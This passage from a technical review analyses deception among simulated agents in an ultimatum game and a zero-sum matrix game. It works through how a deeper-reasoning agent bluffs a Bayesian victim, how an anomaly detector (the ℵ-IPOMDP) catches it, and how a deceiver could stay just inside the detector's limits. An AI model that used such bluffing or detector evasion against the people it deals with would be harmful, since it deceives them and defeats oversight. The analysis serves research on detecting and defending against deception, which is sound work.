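$$P(a\mid\eta)=\frac{e^{(1-a-\eta)/0.1}}{\sum_{a'}e^{(1-a'-\eta)/0.1}}=\frac{e^{-10a}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-10a'}}$$

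The threshold cancels out, so both senders open in the same way. Each additional 0.1 makes an opening offer about 2.7 times less likely. An offer of 0.5 has a probability of about 0.004 from either threshold sender and 1/11, or 0.091, from the random sender. If the receiver starts with a probability of 1/3 for each type, then

$$P(\text{random}\mid 0.5)=\frac{\tfrac13\times 0.091}{\tfrac13\times 0.091+\tfrac23\times 0.0043}\approx 0.91$$

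A single offer thus raises the receiver's belief that the sender is random from 0.33 to 0.91. Repeating the calculation for other opening offers shows how much the sender has to give up to create this belief.

| Opening offer | Probability from the random sender | Probability from each threshold sender | Belief that the sender is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.632 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.233 | 0.16 |
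| 0.2 | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.091 | 0.031 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 | 0.091 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.004 | 0.91 |

These figures assume that threshold senders can open with an offer of 0. The printed formula for their offers excludes 0, although Alon and colleagues report that these senders open at or near it. If they could not offer 0, an opening offer of 0.5 would raise the belief to 0.80.

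The deceiver can bluff with a smaller offer when honest senders are more predictable. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* uses the same game with a temperature of 0.01, at which threshold senders almost always open with 0. An offer of 0.1 therefore makes the receiver nearly certain that the sender is random, and the deceiver opens with between 0.1 and 0.4. At a temperature of 1, threshold senders are so erratic that even an offer of 0.5 would raise the receiver's belief that the sender is random only from 0.33 to 0.34.

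The deception also depends on the receiver's starting probabilities. A receiver that initially gave random senders a probability of 0.01 would raise it to only 0.18 after an offer of 0.5, so the deceiver would have to open more generously. If the receiver's list contained no random sender, the deceiver could not pose as one. But Alon and colleagues point out that it could pose as any other type that the receiver treats better than the deceiver's true type.

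### Why later low offers do not expose the sender

Once the receiver believes that the sender is random, the sender cuts its offers sharply. Alon and colleagues explain that a random sender makes every offer with the same probability, so eleven offers of 0.1 in a row are as likely as any other sequence of eleven. A low offer alone is therefore never evidence against the random sender. Bayes' rule compares only the types on the receiver's list, so the receiver's belief that the sender is random falls only if a threshold sender would have been more likely to make the offer.

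This explanation is incomplete, because a threshold sender also cuts its offer after an acceptance. Suppose the deceiver opens with an offer of 0.5, then offers 0.1 in every later round, and the receiver accepts each time. Under the published rules, the receiver's belief that the sender is random should fall from 0.91 to 0.81, then 0.58, then 0.32. But in the simulation that Alon and colleagues illustrate, the receiver continues to favour the random sender through all 12 rounds.

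A deceiver can keep the receiver believing that it is a random sender by ignoring the receiver's replies, as a random sender would. A threshold sender never raises an offer the receiver has just accepted or lowers one it has just refused. If the receiver accepts 0.1 and the deceiver then offers 0.2, neither threshold sender could have made that offer, so the receiver's belief that the sender is random rises to 1. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so the deceiver can offer 0.1 from then on without lowering that belief.

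On average, the deceiver keeps 40% more than the receiver expects if its threshold is 0.1, and 70% more if its threshold is 0.5. Simple arithmetic gives a figure close to 70%. A receiver that is sure its partner is random expects each of them to get 6 units over the game. If the deceiver instead offers 0.5 once and 0.1 eleven times, it keeps 10.4 units, 73% more than the receiver expected, and the receiver gets 1.6.

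### Estimating the victim's loss

Alon and colleagues estimate the victim's loss in each round as its actual reward minus its expected reward:

$$\widehat{\text{Reg}}_t=r_t-E(r_t),\qquad E(r_t)=\sum_\theta P_{t-1}(\theta)\,r_t(\theta)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, $r_t(\theta)$ is the reward the victim would expect from a sender of type $\theta$, and $P_{t-1}(\theta)$ is its belief in that type before the round. After accepting an opening offer of 0.5, the victim expects about 0.46 in the next round, mostly because it believes the sender is probably random. If it gets 0.1, which Alon and colleagues call the "sucker payoff", the estimate is 0.1 − 0.46 = −0.36.

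One such result means little, since a random sender offers 0.1 or less in 2 rounds out of 11. But the probability of it doing so eleven times in a row is about 7 in a billion. The receiver's Bayesian update misses this because it only compares the types on the list with each other, without testing whether any of them fits well. An anomaly detector can use the accumulated shortfall as a warning, even if the receiver doesn't know what the sender is doing.

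The estimate can exaggerate the damage because it measures the loss against an expectation that the deceiver created. The receiver earned 1.6 units, 4.4 less than the 6 it expected, but this sender was never going to give it 6. Suppose a receiver that knew the sender's threshold could have refused six offers and then accepted 0.5 in each of the remaining rounds. It would have earned 3, so the deception would have reduced the receiver's earnings by 1.4.

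### The same imbalance in other games

Deeper reasoning is also an advantage in a trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee and the trustee decides how much to return. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) describes 200 simulated games for each pairing of players one level of reasoning apart, with trustees that felt little guilt about keeping the money. Trustees that reasoned more deeply than the investor exploited the investor, while investors that reasoned more deeply saw through the trustee and invested less. From level 4 upwards, extra depth made no qualitative difference to the players' behaviour.

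A second game from Alon and colleagues shows that a deceiver is also vulnerable to an opponent who reasons one level deeper. One of two payoff tables is chosen at random and used for 12 rounds. In each round, one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The row player wins the amount in the chosen cell, and the column player loses it.

| Payoff table and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
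| Table 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player sometimes knows which table is in force, but the column player never does. A level −1 row player assumes its opponent picks each column equally often. If it knows table 1 is in force, it expects an average of 2 from the top row and 0.67 from the bottom row, so it usually plays top. A level 0 column player takes a play of top as a sign of table 1 and picks the middle column, where it loses nothing.

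A level 1 row player opens with the bottom row instead, so that the column player infers table 2. The column player then picks the left column, which is harmless under table 2 but loses it 4 points under table 1. The gap between the two players' rewards averaged about 7 points, close to the maximum of 8.

A level 2 column player expects this bluff. When the row player plays bottom under table 1, the column player picks the right-hand column and wins 2. The level 1 row player has no model of a column player that could recognise the bluff, so it attributes these choices to the occasional random errors of a level 0 player. The receiver in the ultimatum game makes a similar mistake when it attributes the sender's plan to chance, but it can see its earnings fall short. In this game, the players learn their payoffs only after the last round, so to react in time, a victim has to judge its opponent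 by its moves alone.

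## Detecting a deceiver without understanding its plan

The receiver in the ultimatum game has no model of its deceiver, but it can notice that none of the senders it can model would behave as this one does. Alon and colleagues use this idea in a defence called the ℵ-IPOMDP, where the Hebrew letter aleph stands for the types an agent cannot model. An anomaly detector checks whether each type the agent can model would plausibly have produced what the agent has seen. If none would, the agent stops acting on its beliefs and switches to a fixed "out-of-belief" policy.

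The approach comes from computer security, where intrusion detectors look for users who have logged in correctly but don't behave like the owner of the account. Alon and colleagues compare the deceiver to a parasite that enters an ant colony disguised as an ant, then eats instead of working. Unlike many intrusion detectors, the approach doesn't need labelled examples of attacks, only the agent's own models of ordinary behaviour.

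### Judging each type separately

The detector compares each type with what happened, not just with the other types as Bayes' rule does. After every round, the agent does the following.

1. It simulates how each type would have acted up to now, including that type's reactions to the agent's own moves.
2. It checks whether the other agent's actual sequence of actions is typical of the type.
3. It checks whether its own total reward lies within the range it would expect from the type.
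4. It strikes off any type that fails either test.
5. If at least one type remains, it acts on its beliefs as usual. Otherwise, it adopts the out-of-belief policy.

In symbols,

$$f_t(\theta)=f_{t-1}(\theta)\times Z^1_t(\theta)\times Z^2_t(\theta)$$

where $Z^1$ is the typicality test and $Z^2$ the reward test, each equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Every type starts with $f=1$. Once $f$ has fallen to 0 for some type, no later result can raise it, so the type stays off the list for good. Alon and colleagues justify this by assuming that agents cannot change type during an interaction. If a sender was not random in round 3, it isn't random in round 4 either.

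This makes the detector much stricter than the trust score in Piazza and Behzadan's message check, which a deceiver could restore with one well-chosen move. Here, a sender cannot make up for a run of stingy offers with one generous offer, and an honest sender cannot recover from an unlucky run either.

### Testing the sequence of actions

The typicality test has two versions. The simpler one compares how often each action has occurred with how often the type should choose it:

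$$\big|\hat F(a)-F_\theta(a)\big|\le\delta\,F_\theta(a)\quad\text{for every action }a$$

Here $\hat F(a)$ is the observed share of action $a$, $F_\theta(a)$ is its probability under type $\theta$, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. With $\delta=0.5$, an action with a 20% probability under the type may make up between 10% and 30% of the observed actions.

When the record is short, a random sender fails the test unless $\delta$ is large. In the ultimatum game, such a sender makes each of 11 offers with probability 1/11. After one round, the only offer made has a share of 1, which is 11 times its expected share, so $\delta$ must be at least 10 for the sender to pass. Even after 12 rounds, some offer must have occurred at least twice, so no sequence can pass with $\delta$ below 0.83. Alon and colleagues therefore let $\delta$ change from round to round.

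The frequency test also ignores order and works only for a type whose choices don't depend on what has happened before. A threshold sender's offers depend on the receiver's replies. For such types, Alon and colleagues use gzip, a common file-compression program that shortens text by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. The agent simulates 200 sequences for each type, compresses each separately, and works out how much shorter each became. It then compresses the real sequence. The type passes if

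$$q_\delta\le c\le q_{1-\delta}$$

where $c$ is the compression ratio of the real sequence, and $q_\delta$ and $q_{1-\delta}$ are percentiles of the simulated ratios. With $\delta=0.1$, the real sequence must fall within the middle 80% of the simulations. With $\delta=0.3$, it must fall within the middle 40%. A larger $\delta$ thus makes the compression test stricter, although it makes the frequency test more lenient.

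A sequence that compresses too well is suspiciously repetitive if the sender is expected to be random, while one that compresses too badly may be suspiciously varied if the sender has regular habits.

### Testing the total reward

The reward test looks for the shortfall in the victim's earnings that a deceiver's profit causes. For each type, the agent simulates both sides' moves, adds up its own simulated rewards, and checks that its real total lies between two percentiles of the simulated totals:

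$$q_\omega\le\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_i\le q_{1-\omega}$$

The parameter $\omega$ works like $\delta$ in the compression test, so a larger value narrows the range. Some passages of the paper describe a small $\omega$ as the strict setting, but in the published algorithm a larger $\omega$ is stricter. An earlier version by Alon and colleagues compared the reward with a confidence interval around its expected value. Using simulated totals instead avoids assuming that rewards follow a bell curve.

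The agent can simulate its own models to choose values of $\delta$ and $\omega$ that keep false alarms rare. It has no model of a deceiver to simulate, so it cannot choose these values to keep missed deceivers rare in the same way.

### Five offers from a deceiver

The sender from the previous section opens with 0.5, then offers 0.1 in every round. Suppose the receiver accepts each offer. The table compares the receiver's total with the range for a random sender, using exact percentiles instead of 200 simulations.

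| Round | Offer | Receiver's total | Range with ω = 0.1 | Range with ω = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 to 3.4 | 2.1 to 2.9 |

The opening offer of 0.5 eliminates both threshold senders, which open with 0.2 or less about 95% of the time. Only the random sender remains. With $\omega=0.1$, it fails in round 3, when the total of 0.7 is below 0.8. With $\omega=0.3$, it fails in round 2. The receiver then has no type left, which triggers the alarm.

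Bayes' rule alone would not have warned the receiver by then, because it still favours the random sender after the third offer.

The compression test takes longer to react. If the agent writes each offer as a single character, the sequence reads 5, 1, 1, 1, 1. gzip can shorten such a short text only by replacing a repeat of at least three characters, and the first such repeat is complete in round 5. The compressed sequence is then two bytes shorter than almost any random one. A random sender would make four identical offers in rounds 2 to 5 only once in 1,331 games, so the sequence fails the test.

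The example also shows why the reward test needs its upper limit. Alon and colleagues mention that a designer could make the test react only to rewards that are too low, since a high reward does the receiver no harm. But threshold senders make low offers too, so without an upper limit the opening offer of 0.5 would not have eliminated them, and they could have kept the alarm from going off.

To pass both tests, a deceptive sender has to raise its offers and vary them. Passing the reward test with $\omega=0.1$ through all 12 rounds would require it to give the receiver a total of at least about 4.6, compared with 1.6 under its original plan. It could do this by offering a little under 0.4 every time, but the compression test would detect the repetition.

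### Refusing to play along

The alarm shows that the other agent is outside the agent's model, but not what the other agent is planning. The agent therefore needs a response that doesn't depend on predicting the other agent.

In a zero-sum game, Alon and colleagues use the minimax policy, which gives the agent the best result it can guarantee against any opponent. Assuming the worst is reasonable in such a game because the opponent gains whatever the agent loses.

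Minimax is little help in the ultimatum game, where both players can gain from agreement. The sender can offer nothing, so the receiver can guarantee itself only zero, and it can do that either by accepting every offer or by refusing every offer. Alon and colleagues instead have the receiver refuse every offer for the rest of the game, a form of permanent retaliation that game theorists call a grim trigger.

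When the receiver refuses an offer of 0.1, it loses 0.1 and the sender loses 0.9. A receiver that reconsidered each round would often gain more by accepting, and a sender that predicted this could ignore the threat of refusal. The threat is credible because the alarm triggers refusal automatically. Alon and colleagues describe this as the receiver's commitment to "cut off its nose to spite both faces".

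The sender in the example would have kept 10.4 units against an unprotected receiver. Against a receiver with $\omega=0.1$, it keeps at most 2.3 before the refusals begin if it follows the same plan, but can keep about 7.4 if it stays within the reward limits. A sender that can work this out will give up part of its profit to avoid the alarm.

The threat of refusal deters only a sender that can foresee it. Alon and colleagues' deceiver can simulate its victim completely and knows exactly how the detector works. This knowledge makes the threat effective, though it would usually weaken a security system. A random sender doesn't react to refusals, so a receiver that refuses it only loses money. The threat also fails against an agent that bluffs from habit, because that agent has no plan to revise. At best, it would learn from repeated refusals, after both sides had lost money on them.

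Even a deceiver with perfect foresight can betray the receiver in the last round without being punished, because the receiver has no later offers to refuse. Alon and colleagues say the method should also guard against such betrayals.

### Results in the ultimatum game

Alon and colleagues repeated their simulations of a level 1 sender and a level 0 receiver with the detector added. In their main example, with $\delta=0.1$ and $\omega=0.3$, senders with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 both still posed as random, but they varied their offers more and could no longer keep them uniformly low. Eventually the receiver's total fell below the permitted range, and it began refusing offers. The ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's was more than 40% lower than without the detector.

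With $\delta=0.3$, the compression test became stricter, and the low-threshold sender set off the alarm after six rounds. The reward ratio still fell, although the game effectively ended sooner. Across all settings, the reward test was more likely than the compression test to trigger the alarm. The compression test triggered it first more often when $\omega$ was 0.1 or 0.2, which left the reward limits wide.

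A lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean the receiver is better off. In the example without a detector, the ratio is 6.5. A 40% reduction would bring it to 3.9, but that could happen because the receiver earns more or because both players earn less. The receiver's reward is a better measure of protection. Alon and colleagues report it for 25 settings, combining five values of $\delta$ with five of $\omega$, and compare it with the "sucker payoff" of 0.1 per round.

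| Sender | Comparison without the detector | Receiver's average reward per round with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver with a threshold of 0.1 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 in most settings, and about 0.2 at best |
| Deceiver with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 only when δ and ω are both 0.1 |
| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 with low values of δ and ω, and close to nothing with high values |

Some detector settings cut the receiver's reward against the low-threshold deceiver by more than half compared with playing without a detector. Low values of both parameters worked best, because they let the sender keep making somewhat better offers instead of driving it into an early breakdown.

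The high-threshold sender has less room to compromise. It values only what it keeps above 0.5 in each round, so the original deception is worth 4.4 to it over the game. Staying within the reward limits with $\omega=0.1$ would reduce that to 1.4. In most settings it set off the alarm quickly, and both players then earned very little. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence because deception no longer benefits the sender, but the receiver earns less than if it had let itself be deceived.

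The main drawback is that the receiver wrongly rejects truly random senders. Even with $\delta$ and $\omega$ at 0.1, it did so in a substantial share of games, though in fewer than half. With high values, it rejected almost all of these senders. The false alarms came mostly from the typicality test in the early rounds and from the reward test later.

The percentiles make such errors unavoidable. With $\omega=0.3$, as in the main example, the receiver rules out a random sender in the first round if the receiver accepts an opening offer below 0.3 or above 0.7. A random sender makes such an offer in 6 games out of 11. The receiver repeats the test every round and never reverses a failure, so the risk of error grows each round.

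The detector's best settings raise the receiver's reward by about 0.1 per round against a low-threshold deceiver and lower it by about 0.1 per round against a random sender. On these rough figures, the detector is worth using only if the receiver meets such deceivers at least as often as it meets random senders. The detector would help more in a population where deceivers could choose their victims and avoided protected receivers, but the simulations fix who meets whom.

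### The row and column game

In the zero-sum row and column game, payoffs stay hidden until after the last round, so the reward test can't be used and only the typicality test is left. Alon and colleagues use the frequency version of it because they expect the column player's choices to be nearly deterministic.

The level 1 row player has the detector, and it faces a level 2 column player that sees through its bluff. When table 1 applies, the row player expects its opponent to choose the left column. Without the detector, it attributes the opponent's repeated choice of the right column to random error.

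That explanation is very unlikely. Once a level 0 column player was convinced that table 2 was in force, it would expect to score 2 points less by choosing the right column than the left. At the temperature of 0.1 used in the simulations, it would choose right about once in 500 million rounds. The frequency test therefore fails, and the row player adopts the minimax policy.

In table 1, the bottom row could lose 2 points, while the top row never scores less than 0. The row player therefore switches to the top row, as an honest level −1 player would. The level 2 column player responds with the middle column, and from then on both players score 0. The detector thus protects the row player, a would-be deceiver, from a cleverer one by making it play honestly.

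The minimax policy works well here because the row player knows which table is in force. A level 0 column player does not know this, so the policy would help it less. At best, it could guarantee losing no more than 2 points a round by always choosing the right column, compared with the 4 points it loses each round when the bluff succeeds.

The column player might never get the chance to switch, though. If table 1 is in force and the column player chooses left, the row player wins 4 points from either row, so it can play the bottom row in all 12 rounds without giving up any points. An honest row player under table 2 would do the same, so the column player has no unusual behaviour to detect, and it cannot see its losses until the game is over. This game seems to be an exception to Alon and colleagues' argument that a deceiver has to depart from typical behaviour at some point to profit.

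### Imitation, error and unknown plans

A deceiver can escape the detector without imitating another type perfectly. It can stay just inside the detector's limits by simulating the detector and working out how little it can give away without setting it off. Alon and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The detector limits how much the deceiver can gain, but it doesn't make the deceiver reveal its type, and Alon and colleagues say it encourages the deceiver to learn a new deception.

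The values of $\delta$ and $\omega$ that work best against a low-threshold deceiver are not the best against a high-threshold one or a random sender, and the receiver has to choose them before it knows which opponent it faces. Alon and colleagues suggest that agents could learn the values from experience, although a capable opponent could then try to influence what they learn.

The alarm also doesn't help the receiver bargain, because it doesn't reveal the sender's threshold. Alon and colleagues consider letting the victim respond by reasoning more deeply, but warn that this could start a computationally demanding arms race. They expect the detector to work much the same against deceivers above level 1 in the ultimatum game, but have not tested this.

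Perhaps the most serious limit is that the alarm shows only that the agent's models have failed. Alon and colleagues assume that this can happen only because of the other agent's depth of reasoning, but in a real encounter there are many other possible reasons. For example, an honest sender that always splits the money equally could set off the alarm. Its opening offer of 0.5 is too generous for a threshold sender, so the receiver rules out both threshold types. Its total matches what a random sender would be expected to offer, but five identical offers in a row are far too repetitive for one. If the receiver writes each offer as one character, as before, the random type fails the compression test in round 5, and the receiver starts refusing a fair partner's offers of half the money.

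Unexpected generosity can thus trigger an alarm, which Alon and colleagues recognise as a problem. The generosity may come from a partner that cares more about fairness than the receiver expected, but it may also be the first stage of a longer deception. Honest agents that make frequent mistakes also make deception harder to detect, because the detector has to allow more variation, and deceivers can hide within it.

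A partner that reasons too little can also set off the alarm. A level 2 agent models others only as level 1, so it may find a level 0 partner's behaviour abnormal, even though its model of a level 1 agent already contains a level 0 agent. Alon and colleagues propose having the agent consider every lower level, which would fix this fault. They also suggest replacing the pass-or-fail verdict with a score for how well each type fits, so that a slight mismatch does not have to lead to permanent refusal. If the agents could communicate, the receiver might send a warning before refusing. They suggest that a computer security system could probe a suspicious user to confirm who it is.

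*Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026), a two-page summary of Alon's doctoral research, presents the method as a way to avoid reasoning too much or too little about others. An agent uses theory of mind while its predictions hold and falls back on a precomputed policy when they fail. Alon describes these agents as "somewhat resistant to manipulation", which is a fair reading of the simulations, and reports no new experiments. He now wants to build agents that adjust their depth of reasoning to the opponent and the situation. He plans to identify what prompts an agent to change depth and to train a separate process that monitors these changes. Such an agent could revise its model of the other agent when its predictions fail, whereas the present one can only stop using the model.

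## When a defender sees deception that is not there

An anomaly detector raises a false alarm when an agent cannot explain what an honest partner does. An agent that reasons deeply can also misjudge an honest partner by over-mentalising, which means attributing more layers of reasoning to the partner than the partner uses. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* gives the example of someone who waves to a friend in the street and gets no wave back because the friend didn't see it. The person waving could decide that the friend saw the wave and chose to ignore it, or even that the friend came to that street to snub them.

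In a strict hierarchy, an agent can't avoid seeing deception that isn't there when its partner is simple enough. A level 2 agent treats every strategic partner as level 1, so it looks for a plan behind the moves of a level −1 partner that has none.

### How a level 2 receiver resists a deceiver

Alon and colleagues studied the problem in the 12-round ultimatum game, running each pairing of agents 20 times. Each receiver's minimum acceptable offer was either 0 or 0.35. All the agents except the random sender made very few mistakes.

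A level 1 sender poses as random so that a level 0 receiver will stop holding out for more. The level 2 receiver expects this and pretends to have a higher minimum than it does. The sender thinks it has fooled a level 0 receiver, which should now accept anything above its minimum. If the level 2 receiver has a minimum of 0 but refuses an offer of 0.1, the sender concludes that the minimum must be 0.35. One refusal should be enough to convince the sender, because a fooled level 0 receiver with a minimum of 0 would refuse 0.1 only about once in 22,000 rounds. The sender then has to offer 0.4, the smallest possible offer above 0.35.

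The trick worked mainly on senders with a threshold of 0.5. Those with a threshold of 0.1 were already making fairly generous offers, so the refusals changed little.

### One low offer, two readings

The same receiver misreads simpler senders. Suppose a sender opens by offering nothing. Both receivers start with a probability of 1/3 for a random sender and 1/3 for each of the two threshold senders, but they disagree about how threshold senders behave. The level 0 receiver thinks they are level −1, and such senders almost always open with 0. A random sender does so once in 11 games, so

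$$P_0(\text{random}\mid 0)=\frac{\tfrac13\times 0.091}{\tfrac13\times 0.091+\tfrac23\times 1}\approx 0.04$$

The level 2 receiver thinks that threshold senders are level 1 and open with between 0.1 and 0.4 to look random. An offer of 0 doesn't fit that plan. Even if a level 1 sender opened with 0 once in 1,000 games,

$$P_2(\text{random}\mid 0)=\frac{\tfrac13\times 0.091}{\tfrac13\times 0.091+\tfrac23\times 0.001}\approx 0.98$$

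The level 0 receiver correctly decides that it can bargain, and it refuses. The level 2 receiver decides that its partner acts randomly and that bargaining is pointless.

An opening offer of 0.2 has the opposite effect. The level 0 receiver is almost certain that it comes from a random sender. If level 1 senders choose equally among 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the level 2 receiver puts the probability of a random sender at only 0.15 and suspects deception. This suspicion is correct only if the sender is a deceiver.

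In the simulations, the level 2 receiver needed five rounds on average to recognise a random sender, compared with two for the level 0 receiver. The level 2 receiver failed to recognise level −1 threshold senders. These senders raise their offers only after a refusal, and a receiver that thinks its partner is random has no reason to refuse, so it never sees the evidence that would correct its belief.

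### What the mistake costs

Alon and colleagues graph the rewards without listing the values, but the rules of the game give rough totals. The table covers a receiver with a minimum of 0 over 12 rounds.

| Sender | Level 0 receiver earns | Level 2 receiver earns |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, posing as random | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Truly random | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Level −1 with a threshold | 3.0 | 1.1 at most |

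In the top row, the deceiver first offers the level 0 receiver 0.2, then offers 0.1 eleven times. The level 2 receiver refuses once and then gets 0.4 in each remaining round. In the middle row, the level 2 receiver refuses every offer below 0.4 for five rounds. It loses only about 0.3 by doing so, because a random sender makes few offers that are both low and worth having.

The largest loss is in the bottom row. A level 0 receiver earns 3 by holding out for offers of 0.5. A level 2 receiver gains nothing from an opening offer of 0, whether it accepts or refuses. If it happens to refuse, the next offer is 0.1, which it accepts, and the sender keeps offering 0.1. If it accepts the 0, the sender has no reason to offer more.

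On these figures, a level 2 receiver gains 3.1 against a deceiver and loses at least 1.9 against a naive threshold sender. If it met only these two kinds of sender, deeper reasoning would help on average only if more than about 38% of them were deceivers.

A receiver with a minimum of 0.35 should avoid much of this loss by accident. It refuses any lower offer, even from a sender it thinks is random, and its refusals lead a threshold sender to raise its offers to 0.4.

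An earlier version of the study, *Between prudence and paranoia* by Alon, Schulz and colleagues, found the same pattern with ten rounds and somewhat more erratic agents. In it, scepticism made the receiver slower to recognise random senders and worse at exploiting naive ones.

### Too rich a model or too tight a threshold

The over-mentalising receiver and the anomaly detector can both wrongly suspect an honest partner, but they need different fixes. Widening the limits in Alon and colleagues' detector makes false alarms rarer, but an over-mentalising receiver has no such limits to adjust. Its list of possible partner types includes elaborate schemers but not the simple partner it faces, so updating by Bayes' rule makes it confident in the wrong explanation.

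The detector could even reveal the other mistake. If a level 2 receiver has earned 0.1 in two rounds, its earnings are below the detector's expected range for a random sender, even with fairly loose limits. The detector would trigger and the receiver would start refusing offers, which would make a threshold sender improve them. But the detector's fixed response in this game is to refuse every later offer, so the receiver would turn down the better offers too.

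### Noise and the link to paranoia

Alon and colleagues also made the agents much more erratic by raising the temperature from 0.01 to 1. The level 2 receiver then mistook a random sender for a level 1 sender with a low threshold that often made mistakes. It still overestimated the sender's reasoning, but attributed the odd offers to error rather than deception. Alon and colleagues conclude that noisy behaviour leads to false suspicion only if the observer thinks it is intentional.

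They propose over-mentalising as a possible mechanism for paranoia, which researchers have often linked to a deficit in theory of mind. The simulations support the narrower claim that an agent can form false suspicions through sound inference if it overestimates how deeply another agent reasons. The simulations include no human participants, and the agents cannot change their depth of reasoning, whereas people often can.

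The level 2 receiver loses most to threshold senders, because it wrongly believes that they are random and that nothing it does will matter. Alon and colleagues call this a form of helplessness. It doesn't look much like paranoia, since the receiver suspects nobody. The receiver does become suspicious of random senders, but this suspicion fades after a few rounds and does little harm.

Alon and colleagues suggest testing the idea by having people play against computer senders that reason at different depths. They predict that people with more paranoid traits will reason too deeply about simple partners, but do as well as other people against a level 1 deceiver.

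### Allowing for every lower level

One remedy is to stop assuming that the partner is exactly one level below. In the cognitive hierarchy of the economists Camerer, Ho and Chong, an agent considers every lower level and gives each a starting probability from a Poisson distribution, cut off below the agent's own level. If $n$ is the number of steps above the simplest level, the weight is

$$f(n)\propto\frac{\lambda^n}{n!}$$

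where $\lambda$ sets how deeply the agent expects others to think. With $\lambda=1.5$, the simplest level gets a weight of 1, the next 1.5 and the one after that 1.125. Senders in the ultimatum game are either level −1 or level 1, so a level 2 receiver would start by giving 47% to level −1 and 53% to level 1 for each threshold.

With this remedy, the receiver no longer misreads an opening offer of 0. It gives the random sender a probability of about 0.09 and a level −1 threshold sender about 0.91, so it refuses the offer and bargains. It also keeps most of its protection against deception, since after an opening offer of 0.2 it still gives a level 1 deceiver a probability of about 0.74. Alon and colleagues suggested this remedy but did not simulate it.

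Considering every lower level takes more computation than considering only the next one down. In a strict hierarchy, a level 2 agent contains three nested models, one each for levels 1, 0 and −1. If the agent and each of its models consider all the levels below them, the agent contains seven models, unless it can reuse its results. Alon still described the approach as computationally demanding in 2026.

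Learning agents have used such a prior, though not against deception. Wen, Yang and Wang (2019), in *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning*, trained one kind of agent that assumes its partner reasons exactly one level below it and another that mixes all lower levels with $\lambda=1.5$. They tested both in a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come closest to a fixed fraction of the average. When the fraction is 0.7, players who reason without limit should all pick 0. Two agents of the first kind, playing each other, reached 0, while two ordinary reinforcement learners that did not model each other settled at 18.6. In matches against six other learning methods, agents with the mixed prior did best.

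Wen and colleagues had to simplify the recursion to keep the computation manageable. When an agent simulates lower levels, it considers a single action at each step instead of the full range, and alternate levels share the same network parameters. The weights on the levels also stay fixed during play, so the agent hedges against partners of different reasoning depths but doesn't work out which kind it has met. The receiver in the ultimatum game would have to work that out.

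### Choosing a depth before modelling

Wagner and colleagues propose that an agent should decide whether and how deeply to model its partner's mind before inferring what the partner believes. They argue that shallow modelling is often enough for cooperation, while competition calls for more depth. Deeper modelling also takes more time and computation, which its benefits may not justify. According to *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), de Weerd and colleagues found that higher levels of theory of mind helped in unpredictable negotiations but did harm in simpler ones.

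A defender can't choose shallow reasoning whenever a task looks cooperative, because a deceiver will try to make it look that way. Wagner and colleagues also note that there may be no single correct depth of reasoning if partners vary.

They tested only a small part of the proposal. They gave three OpenAI models 100 questions from each of two sets of stories about false beliefs and asked how many layers of belief each question involved. GPT-4o was right 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the set and the prompt. But all the models scored the same with and without the story, so they could get the answer from the wording of the question alone, which an agent facing a stranger doesn't have.

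Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested agents that estimate a partner's depth while playing. They first showed that a mismatch can ruin even a game in which nobody gains from deception. Two agents built on the language model Llama 3.3 chose between two options for 15 rounds, and each earned 5 points whenever their choices differed. Every episode began with matching choices, and the agents remembered only the previous round. Pairs one level apart earned the maximum of 75 points each, while pairs at the same level or two levels apart earned 0. Two level 0 agents, for example, each expected the other to switch after a failed round, so neither switched. (Mu and colleagues start their count at 0, so their levels are one higher.)

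The adaptive agent simulates a level −1, a level 0 and a level 1 partner. In every round, each simulated partner predicts the real partner's move, and the agent counts its mistakes. One version of the agent follows the simulated partner with the fewest mistakes. The other, called Hedge, picks one at random, with each simulated partner's weight divided by $e$ (about 2.7) for every mistake it has made. With partners of fixed depth, both versions earned between 70 and 75 points.

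To do this, the agent has to run three simulations per move, and it sometimes loses a round or two while it learns. It can also fail when its partner adapts in the same way. Two agents of the first version earned 0 points together because they kept changing their estimates at the same time, while two Hedge agents earned 68 because their random choices broke the pattern. Mismatches also mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the agents more erratic.

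These agents adjust their estimates of a partner but do no reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues did, however, pair them with a partner trained by reinforcement learning in a cooperative cooking game, and the agents treated it mostly as level −1. None of the tasks involved deception, and a deceiver could exploit the method by acting naively at first. If it made five moves that fit level −1 and not level 1, a Hedge agent would favour the naive explanation by about 148 to 1. The deceiver could then make five revealing moves before the two explanations had equal weight again.

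## When the model of the other agent is wrong

Considering several possible depths of reasoning, goals or habits for a partner helps an agent only if one of them fits. If the partner's true type is not among those the agent considers, the agent can become almost certain of a false one.

### Certainty about a false type

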